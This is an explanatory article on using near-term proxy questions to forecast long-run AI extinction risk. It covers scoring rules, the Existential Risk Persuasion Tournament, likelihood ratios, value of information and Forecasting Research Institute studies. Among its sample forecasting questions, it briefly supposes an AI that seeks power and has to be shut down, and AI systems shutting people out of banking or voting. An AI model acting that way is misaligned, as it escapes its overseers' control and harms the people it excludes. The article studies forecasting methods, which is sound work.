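# Which near-term forecasting questions are informative about long-term AI risk

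## The forecasting problem and the idea of a proxy question

People who study long-term risk from artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how likely AI is to kill much or all of humanity by the end of this century. Published estimates range from a fraction of 1% to more than 10%, and nobody will be able to check them for decades. Since about 2022, a few forecasting researchers have tried to work around this delay with proxy questions, which usually resolve within a few years and are chosen for what their answers imply about a later, more important event. The question about that later event is called the ultimate question, and in this field it is most often whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Medical researchers have long done something similar, judging drugs by early measurements such as blood pressure when the outcome that matters, such as a stroke, may be years away.

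### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes, no or some number. Their wording can change the answer. Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, has a 2021 question titled *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, but the question was still open that October because only an open-source system counts.

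After a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecaster's probability and the outcome into a number. Two rules are common. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower is better. (Some authors double the score, so that it runs from 0 to 2.) The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it stays dry, and closer to zero is better. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

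Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. Under the Brier score, if she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% but reports 90% raises her expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25.

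A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill because luck affects any one result, so judging skill takes many questions. One part of skill is calibration, which means that about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain should turn out wet. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. An average proper score penalises both poor calibration and uninformative forecasts like these, so organisers of forecasting contests compare averages. Waghmare and Ziegel caution that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

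The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators identified superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year.

### Why the method fails for AI catastrophe

Extinction happens at most once, so calibration cannot be checked across many cases. Questions about it also resolve too late. A Metaculus question on human extinction by 2100, posted by the user jzima (2017), is scheduled to resolve in January 2100, by which time many of the people who have answered it will be dead. When Good Judgment Open posted *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022), it told users that their forecasts would not be scored.

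Another problem is that if extinction occurs, nobody is left to score the forecast, which changes the best strategy as well as removing the reward. The forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* includes a half-joking comment from a Metaculus user who advised everyone to enter the lowest possible probability, since they will get the points if humanity survives and no one will mind if it doesn't. The mathematics supports this advice. Removing the term that applies only if extinction occurs from the expected Brier penalty above leaves (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 no matter what the forecaster believes. The rule is therefore no longer proper, and the same is true of the logarithmic score. Forecasts of a catastrophe that left survivors would avoid this problem, but not the other two.

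### How large the disagreement is

The most careful measurement of people's beliefs about existential risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, held it from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related fields. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, an economist who helped design the tournament, says the team spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had meant anything from annoyance to extinction. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read other teams' forecasts and revised their own. They wrote out their reasons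 at every stage. All participants answered the long-run questions on extinction, and each also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians for AI as the cause, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

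| By the end of | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' estimated probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which uses the same threshold, had a median forecast of 1% in January 2025, between the two groups' estimates.

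Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues attribute this to people looking for confirming evidence more freely when the embarrassment of being wrong is far off. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the worried forecasters sincerely expected a quiet decade followed by a dangerous one.

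The numbers deserve some suspicion. Karger says that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that in a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds rather than percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities, but no one had tested it on them. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% of them, across all fields, had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement.

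For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring as a stopgap for the missing scores. Each participant predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earns more for coming closer. This gives participants feedback in days and a reason to think hard, but it scores them on predicting opinions, not events. Superforecasters did better than experts at this, and Hadshar notes that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

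Even waiting until 2100 would not help much. If AI has not caused human extinction by then, the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% would get a Brier score of 0.00001 and the experts' 3% would get 0.0009, a much smaller difference than one ordinary election question would produce. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for extinction questions because it is more sensitive at low probabilities. Under that rule, the scores would be −0.004 and −0.030. The superforecasters give survival a probability of 99.62% and the experts give it 97%, so observing it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03. We would observe only one case, and telling the two rates apart by counting would take something like a hundred.

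### The proposal

Three months before the XPT opened, Karger and colleagues described a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly tend to have a debatable connection to extinction, while the questions everyone agrees are relevant take decades to resolve. As a remedy, Karger and colleagues suggested asking clusters of short-run questions that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another, so that each question adds information.

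A more ambitious version is the conditional tree, which splits the long-run event into branches according to what happens first. In their invented example, the first branching is whether an AI scores above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. The probability that annual world economic growth exceeds 15% by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it does not. The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 then depends on both answers. Another tree begins with whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series. The probability of such growth is 15% on either branch, so the question is uninformative. They rate a branching question by the gap between the average forecast given yes and the average given no, divided by how much forecasters differ among themselves within each branch. A good question is therefore one whose answer changes the average forecast substantially and brings forecasters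 closer to agreement.

The ratings come from forecasters' own conditional judgments, not from any observed link between programming scores and catastrophe. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on choosing indicators in general, since no one yet knows how fast the predictive links fade with time.

*Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk Benjamin Tereick gave at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford the same year, defines a short-term proxy as a question that is related to the long-term one and resolves earlier. His long-term question was whether AI would have superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks in fifty years, and his proxy was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad within five. A perfect proxy would resolve yes if and only if the long-term event was going to happen, so it would settle the long-term question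 early. Real proxies are imperfect, since an AI may win the medal without superhuman AI following, and superhuman AI may arrive even if no AI wins the medal in time.

Tereick also proposed having specialists write the proxy questions and practised forecasters estimate three numbers for each: the probability that the proxy comes out yes, and the probability of the long-term event if it does and if it doesn't. Specialists can distinguish possible futures that an outsider would never think of, but they aren't necessarily good at assigning probabilities to them. The three numbers are enough to calculate how informative the forecasters think the proxy is, so an organiser can pay the writer of a good question before anything has resolved.

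His example has since come true, with two years to spare, and people still disagree about what it implies for the long-term question.

### The medical parallel, and three uses for a proxy

Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, points out that lowering a patient's high blood pressure doesn't immediately improve physical functioning or daily life. But large trials have shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a company with a new blood pressure drug has to show only that the drug lowers blood pressure. Blood pressure here is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that takes the place of the final outcome that matters to patients. Using a surrogate saves years, may be cheaper or easier to observe, and avoids the confusion of long trials in which many patients die of something unrelated.

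Doctors accept blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke because researchers measured both in the same trials. Even so, a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may mislead for drugs that act by another mechanism. No one has comparable data linking a proxy to AI catastrophe.

The medical case also helps show that people want proxies for different purposes. The first is informing, where the answer changes the probability of the final outcome, as a high blood pressure reading changes a doctor's estimate of a patient's chance of a stroke. The second is scoring, where people use the answers to grade forecasters, in the hope that those who do well on questions resolving in 2025 or 2030 also deserve more trust about 2100. The XPT's organisers planned to test this with their data, and so far they have found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The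 third is substituting, where the proxy stands in for the outcome when somebody judges a treatment or a policy, as blood pressure does in a drug trial. Karger and colleagues come close to this when they ask teams to estimate how a policy would change each branch of a conditional tree, including near-term branches, and to add up the effect on the risk of catastrophe.

Substituting a proxy for the outcome has the strictest requirement, because the policy has to change the proxy and the outcome together. Informing only requires that the two tend to go together in the world as it is. Scoring doesn't require the events to be connected, only that forecasting them takes related skills.

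A question can be useful for one purpose and useless for another. Superforecasters earned their title on questions about foreign elections and the price of gold, which are fine for grading people but carry almost no information about AI extinction. The Olympiad question might reasonably change someone's view of how fast AI is advancing, but it is a poor test of forecasters because a single result can't separate skill from luck. It also couldn't stand in for the outcome, because a government could have kept the answer at no for years by forbidding developers to try their systems on Olympiad problems, without making AI any safer.

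## How far one answer can move a long-run probability

The AI experts in the XPT gave a median probability of 3% that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Suppose a forecaster who agrees with them learns the answer to one proxy question. Once she has specified how the proxy and extinction questions are linked, the rules of probability determine how far she should change her 3% estimate and limit how much she can expect to learn.

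### From a test result to a probability

Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, work through a blood sugar test that is positive for 60% of people with diabetes (its sensitivity) and negative for 95% of people without it (its specificity). A positive result is 0.60/0.05 = 12 times as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone without it, and this factor is the likelihood ratio of a positive result. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. If 10% of the people tested have diabetes, a positive result raises a person's probability of having it to 57% and a negative result lowers it to about 4.5%.

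The definitions carry over to proxy questions. Write U for a yes on the ultimate question and c for a yes on the proxy. Sensitivity is then P(c | U), the probability that the proxy comes out yes if the catastrophe is coming, and specificity is P(not c | not U), the probability that it comes out no if the catastrophe isn't. Bayes' rule gives two probabilities after a yes:

P(U | c) = P(c | U) × P(U) / P(c)

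P(not U | c) = P(c | not U) × P(not U) / P(c)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(c) and leaves a rule about odds. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 3% is odds of 0.03/0.97, or 0.031.)

odds of U after a yes = odds of U before × P(c | U) / P(c | not U)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of a yes, which equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity). After a no, the multiplier is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

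Doctors measure a test's sensitivity by testing people they know are ill. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so researchers work backwards from a forecaster's own P(c) and P(U | c).

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI accident will kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and says that a yes would raise her probability of extinction from 3% to 9%. The chance of both the accident and extinction is 0.20 × 0.09 = 1.8%. That leaves 1.2% for extinction without an earlier accident, so a no would lower her probability to 0.012/0.80 = 1.5%. If extinction is coming, the probability of an accident is 0.018/0.03 = 60%, which is the sensitivity. If it isn't, the probability is (0.20 − 0.018)/0.97 = 18.8%, so the specificity is 81.2%. The likelihood ratio of a yes is 0.60/0.188, or about 3.2. Multiplying her prior odds of 0.031 by 3.2 gives odds of 0.099, which matches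 her 9%.

### Why the possible updates must average out

The forecaster had no freedom to choose the 1.5%. Extinction comes either after a yes or after a no, so

P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(not c) × P(U | not c)

and here 0.20 × 9% + 0.80 × 1.5% = 3%. She has a 20% chance of moving up six points and an 80% chance of moving down one and a half, and the two cancel. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give the general reason: if merely thinking about possible future evidence were grounds for changing a belief, the belief was faulty to begin with. They illustrate this with a forecaster who has seen five successes in a row and thinks it 84% likely that the success rate is something other than one half. Another success has a probability of 80% and would raise the 84% by about six points. A failure has a probability of 20% and would lower it by about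 24.

People break this rule easily. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women accused of witchcraft and described how their accusers reasoned. If a woman ran away, that proved her guilt, and if she stayed, the devil had kept her from leaving. Someone who would take an AI accident as proof of danger, and a decade without accidents as proof that AI systems are waiting for a chance to cause harm, makes the same mistake.

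A milder breach happens when people think carefully for the first time. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post on drawing out experts' beliefs, imagines an expert who starts at 10%, considers one related event, and finds that their probabilities with and without the event combine to 13%. The post's formula counts this inconsistency as a sign that the question was informative. But the formula would also give a positive rating to a question that moved someone from 10% to 13% whether or not the event happened. The answer to that question makes no difference to the forecast, so the rating would reflect only the effect of thinking about it.

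The averaging rule also means that P(c) × P(U | c) can't exceed P(U), so a yes can raise the probability of U to at most P(U)/P(c). If a forecaster starts at 3%, an event with a 50% chance can take her no higher than 6%, and only an event with a chance of 10% or less can take her to 30%. For *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about what would change their minds on AI extinction. They point out that someone who starts at one in a million must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever see evidence that takes him to 0.1%.

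### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues rate questions by value of information (VOI), the uncertainty about U that a forecaster expects the answer to remove. They measure uncertainty by entropy. For an event with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in units called bits. Entropy is zero when p is 0% or 100%, and it peaks at one bit when p is 50%. Apart from the base of the logarithm, it is the average penalty that a forecaster expects under the logarithmic score when she reports her true belief. VOI is therefore her expected improvement in score on the ultimate question:

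VOI = H(U) − [P(c) × H(U | c) + P(not c) × H(U | not c)]

percent of maximum VOI = VOI / H(U)

The maximum is H(U) because a question that settled U completely would leave no entropy. Dividing by H(U) allows comparisons between people who start from different probabilities. Someone at 3% has 0.194 bits of entropy, while someone at the superforecasters' 0.38% has only 0.036 and, without the division, would seem to learn little from any question.

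For the accident question, H(3%) = 0.1944, H(9%) = 0.4365 and H(1.5%) = 0.1124. The expected entropy after the answer is 0.20 × 0.4365 + 0.80 × 0.1124 = 0.1772, so VOI is 0.1944 − 0.1772 = 0.0172 bits, or 8.9% of the maximum. Although a yes would triple her estimate, the answer would on average leave more than nine tenths of her uncertainty in place. A yes would make her less certain, since 9% is closer to 50% than 3% is. The expected gain is positive only because a no is more likely and reduces her entropy.

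A more dramatic event would be an AI system killing more than a million people by 2030. Suppose the forecaster gives this a 0.5% chance and says it would raise her probability of extinction from 3% to 50%. The probability of both the event and extinction is then 0.005 × 0.50 = 0.25%, so a no would lower her probability of extinction to 0.0275/0.995 = 2.76%. The sensitivity is 0.0025/0.03 = 8.3%, and the probability of a yes if extinction doesn't happen is 0.0025/0.97 = 0.26%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. Since H(50%) = 1 and H(2.76%) = 0.1824, the expected entropy is 0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.1824 = 0.1865, so VOI is 0.0079 bits, or 4.1% of the maximum.

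The last question is whether an AI model will reach some score on a programming benchmark by the end of next year. She gives it 50%, and would move her probability of extinction from 3% to 3.5% on a yes and 2.5% on a no. The sensitivity is (0.50 × 0.035)/0.03 = 58.3%, the probability of a yes without extinction is (0.50 − 0.0175)/0.97 = 49.7%, and the likelihood ratio is 1.17. The expected entropy is 0.5 × 0.21888 + 0.5 × 0.16866 = 0.19377, down from 0.19439. VOI is 0.0006 bits, or 0.3% of the maximum.

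| | Accident | Million deaths | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 20% | 0.5% | 50% |
| P(U) after a yes | 9% | 50% | 3.5% |
| P(U) after a no | 1.5% | 2.76% | 2.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 3.2 | 32 | 1.17 |
| Likelihood ratio of a no | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Percent of maximum VOI | 8.9% | 4.1% | 0.3% |

### Alarming events, expected events and silence

The forecaster would learn about 26 times as much from an event that killed a million people as from an ordinary accident, but she thinks it 40 times less likely, so she expects to learn less from asking about it. People who suggest questions tend to overlook this. McCaslin and colleagues asked their interviewees for events with at least a 10% chance, but the interviewees still leaned towards dramatic, improbable ones. The researchers sometimes loosened a question's conditions afterwards to make a yes more likely.

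An unlikely event can still be informative if it would precede a large share of possible catastrophes. One superforecaster in the study gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of voting, banking or similar parts of life by 2030, and would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person, the question reached 25% of maximum VOI. It differs from the million-deaths example in sensitivity. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, which is half of this forecaster's total probability of extinction, whereas the million deaths precede only 8% of extinctions in our invented forecaster's estimates.

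Events that everybody expects have the opposite defect, because a yes barely changes the forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives a 95% chance that some AI company will spend more on computing next year than any has before. Even if she thought extinction impossible unless this happened, a yes would raise her probability of extinction only from 3% to 3.16%, and the question would reach about 1.2% of the maximum. More often, the optimist and the pessimist are equally confident that the event will happen, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and a yes changes neither forecast.

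A no can also make a question informative. About a third of the accident question's VOI comes from a no, which is four times as likely as a yes and halves the forecaster's long-run probability. For the million-deaths question, a no supplies less than 2% of the VOI. A quiet decade should therefore reassure someone who expects accidents to come first, but barely affect someone who expects no such warning.

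### Trading sensitivity against specificity

A perfect proxy would have 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity. Tereick observes that even a poor proxy question can easily achieve one of the two. Asking whether superhuman AI will arrive within five years, as a proxy for his question about fifty, gives almost perfect specificity, because the answer is hardly ever yes unless the long-term answer is also yes. But the proxy would miss every future in which such AI takes longer than five years.

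The equivalent question here is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2030. The XPT experts' median for 2030 is less than a hundredth of their median for 2100, which implies a sensitivity of under 1%. At the other extreme, a question on whether anyone will train an AI model next year has nearly perfect sensitivity and almost no specificity. Tereick describes a frontier between such extremes, on which a question writer can't gain specificity without losing sensitivity. The best point on it depends on what the question is for.

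When a catastrophe is improbable, false alarms greatly limit how much a yes can raise its probability. A proxy with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, far better than anyone has reason to expect for AI extinction, would raise a 3% probability of extinction to only 22% on a yes, because most yeses would still come from the 97% of futures in which extinction doesn't happen.

Question writers can trade sensitivity against specificity by combining conditions. Requiring both of two conditions (AND) makes a yes less likely, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Requiring only one of them (OR) raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the formulas for two medical tests whose results are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. Under AND,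 the sensitivities multiply, and so do the false-positive rates. Under OR, the specificities multiply, and so do the rates of missed cases.

Applying these formulas to two questions that each have the numbers of the accident question gives:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability of a yes | P(U) after a yes | P(U) after a no | Percent of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 60% | 81.2% | 20% | 9% | 1.5% | 8.9% |
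| Both conditions (AND) | 36% | 96.5% | 4.5% | 24% | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| Either condition (OR) | 84% | 66.0% | 35.5% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 11.5% |

McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the best questions are joined in these ways. Their experts combined two themes in a new way in ten questions about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Eight of the ten used AND, so the experts seem to have preferred a narrow, strong signal. In this example, though, asking the two questions separately and using both answers would reach 17.4%, because a joined question discards information about which condition failed. Joining is worthwhile mainly when forecasters have time for only one question.

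### Counting the same evidence twice

The 17.4% figure depends on the two answers being independent. If they are, the forecaster can multiply the two questions' likelihood ratios, and two yeses raise her probability from 3% to 24%. If the answers share a cause, multiplying overstates how much her probability should change.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the error can be when repeated tests are treated as independent. It uses records of 1,309 patients in the Oxford area who had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was about 9 each time, so multiplying gives 85 for two positives, which would mean a 40% chance of cancer. But of the 71 patients who tested positive twice, only 8 (11%) had cancer, and the true likelihood ratio was about 16.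 If the tests were independent, counting a positive on either one should have caught 99% of cases. It caught 90%, the same as a single test, because the one patient with cancer whom the first test missed was also negative on the second. Only ten of the patients had cancer, so the figures are rough. The false positives recur because whatever in a healthy person's body sets off the test once will probably set it off again.

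Questions about AI progress share causes in the same way. Suppose the forecaster learns that AI passed five benchmarks, and each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.17. Multiplying the five ratios would take her from 3% to 6.4%. But if all five passes reflect the same general improvement in AI models, they are little more evidence than a single pass, and she should end up near 3.5%.

When McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about four warning signs together, they said that all four happening would multiply the risk of extinction by 10.7. In an earlier survey, one of the four had a multiplier of 23.2 by itself. The two surveys averaged answers differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the forecasters weren't multiplying the effects of the individual signs together. How much two questions overlap also varies between people. *The promise of conditional forecasting*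 describes a pair of questions that are redundant to one person, who thinks both test whether institutions are competent, and separately important to another, who doesn't see the connection.

### When a small update matters

VOI in this sense concerns only beliefs. Decision analysts have long used the phrase for how much an answer lets a decision-maker improve a decision, as LessWrong's *Value of Information* defines it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares choosing now with choosing after a free experiment. A decision-maker who chooses now takes the action with the best expected result. If she runs the experiment first, she takes the best action after each possible outcome, and the value of waiting is the average of those results. Waiting can't be worth less than choosing now, since she can ignore the outcome, and it is worth more only if some outcome would change what she does.

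Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100, and a safeguard would certainly prevent it. The safeguard is worth buying if its cost, in the same units, is less than the percentage probability of extinction. The table gives the value, also in these units, of learning each answer before deciding whether to buy the safeguard.

| Cost of the safeguard | Accident | Million deaths | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
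| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the safeguard costs 3, the forecaster is exactly undecided, so even a half-point update is enough to determine whether she buys it. The benchmark question is then worth slightly more than the million-deaths question, although its share of maximum VOI is about a thirteenth as large. At a cost of 5 or 10, the benchmark question has no value because neither answer would persuade her to buy. At a cost of 2, she would already buy the safeguard, and the accident question is useful only because an answer of no would persuade her not to.

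The choice of proxy also depends on how bad a missed warning would be compared with a false alarm. Fanshawe and colleagues favour treating a bowel cancer result as positive if either test is positive, because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary examination. A government that could easily reverse a safeguard might likewise prefer a sensitive proxy with many false alarms, while a government considering a drastic and permanent measure would want high specificity.

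Every figure in the table depends on the assumption that the safeguard works just as well after the answer arrives. If the accident question resolves in 2030 and the safeguard takes years to build, the loss from waiting for the answer could easily exceed 1.20.

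## Which questions forecasters say would change their minds

The forecaster and her numbers in the previous section were invented. In two studies in 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked real people for the same numbers: the probability of an AI catastrophe, the probability of some earlier event, and the probability of a catastrophe if that event happened. In one study it looked for questions that would change people's minds, and in the other for questions that would bring two opposing camps closer together.

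### From interviews to ratings

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or related subjects and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They had hoped for a balance of views, but they found the experts through their funder's recommendations and their own contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

Interviewees first gave that probability. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise their estimate a lot, picked the best one, and said what their estimate would be if it happened. Assuming it had happened, they repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions.

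Most ideas were too vague to resolve. One expert imagined AI leaving many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some area of administration. The question writers turned this into a question that resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or restrict movement, internet access, housing or work on a similar scale.

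The writers produced 75 questions. Rating them all at 20 minutes each would have taken a person 25 hours, so eight superforecasters first gave every question a snap judgement of about a minute. Five colleagues who knew the experts' views stood in for the experts. On the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings correlated negatively with the ratings that real experts gave later, and the question that the experts rated second had been picked at random from the bottom half of the list. The 62 questions that the researchers dropped may include better ones for the experts.

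The main ratings covered 13 of the interview questions. For comparison, the researchers added ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each, so only four to six of them rated any one question. The average probability of extinction was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts. Everyone received a fixed sum, so nobody earned more for a careful answer. The researchers asked participants to revise their numbers whenever P(c) × P(U | c) was larger than P(U), which is impossible. The superforecasters often made this mistake at first.

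### The scores

The table gives the average percent of maximum VOI for a selection of the questions.

| Question | Resolves by | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting or similar (administrative disempowerment) | 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
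| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | Interviews | 0.54% | 10.19% |
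| No AI is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI | 2027 | Platform | 0.28% | not asked |
| An AI passes a strict version of the Turing test | 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| A machine outscores graduate students on a broad exam | 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Companies let AI do much of their buying | 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% | 0.98% |

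Among the superforecasters, nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. For questions resolving by 2030, the average interview question scored nine times as high as the average platform question (p = .025, so a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in forty). For questions resolving later, it scored eleven times as high, but that gap could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). The superforecasters expected to learn nothing measurable from whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster.

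The comparison favors the interview questions, because most of the 13 had passed a filter designed to find high scorers, while the platform questions were popular ones that nobody had selected for what they imply about extinction. The researchers also included two questions chosen at random from the bottom half of the list, and these scored 0.26% and 0.02% with the superforecasters, no better than the platform questions. The interviews alone may therefore not produce the ninefold gap.

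Single respondents also had a large effect. The superforecaster described in the previous section gave the administrative disempowerment question 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Leaving out that score lowers the average for all the 2030 interview questions from 1.2% to about 0.8%, which is still several times the platform questions' 0.1%. The interview questions therefore still score higher on average, but their ranking isn't very reliable. One respondent's high score also lifted the top question, about a million deaths, and no difference between any two individual questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters agreed most that the pathogen question was informative, though none of them gave it more than 5.2%.

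The snap judgements offer a rough check on whether people rate a question the same way twice. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between superforecasters' first ratings and their considered ratings two months later was only 0.03. The person who gave administrative disempowerment 25% had first given it 1.8%. All the superforecasters gave the revenue question zero in the first round, but it ranked second in the second round. Some of the change may have come from thinking for 20 minutes instead of one. The correlation for the later questions was 0.99, but this is probably largely because one respondent gave the million-deaths question an extreme score both times. Most of the later questions scored low, and the correlations for those were between 0.1 and 0.4.

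### What each group wanted to know

Superforecasters found questions about concrete harm, such as mass deaths or people losing access to their bank accounts, most informative. Experts valued some of these too, and administrative disempowerment was the top question for 2030 in both groups. But experts gave much higher scores than superforecasters did to whether anyone will have built an AI that is both capable and aligned, and to whether machines will match educated humans. Of the 21 experts interviewed, 15 named something to do with alignment as one of the best warning signs.

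Experts and superforecasters would update in opposite directions if no capable, aligned AI exists by 2070. The experts would on average multiply their probability of extinction by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took the absence of such a system to mean that powerful AI had probably not arrived at all, while experts presumably pictured powerful AI that nobody had managed to align.

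The groups also differed on when they expected the evidence to come. The experts' average score was 0.63% for 2030 questions and 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 (p = .043). The superforecasters' averages were 1.2% and 1.5%. So people worried about AI expected to learn very little from the questions on this list by 2030. Poor filtering by their stand-ins may explain part of this.

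### Opponents looking for cruxes

The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists recommended by the funder's staff and people in the effective altruism movement. The ultimate question covered extinction and also a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

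The participants read each other's arguments, debated online, and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how politicians and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

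Participants and researchers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers turned about eleven of them into questions, and participants spent ten minutes forecasting each one. Four of the most promising got more careful wording and an hour of each forecaster's time.

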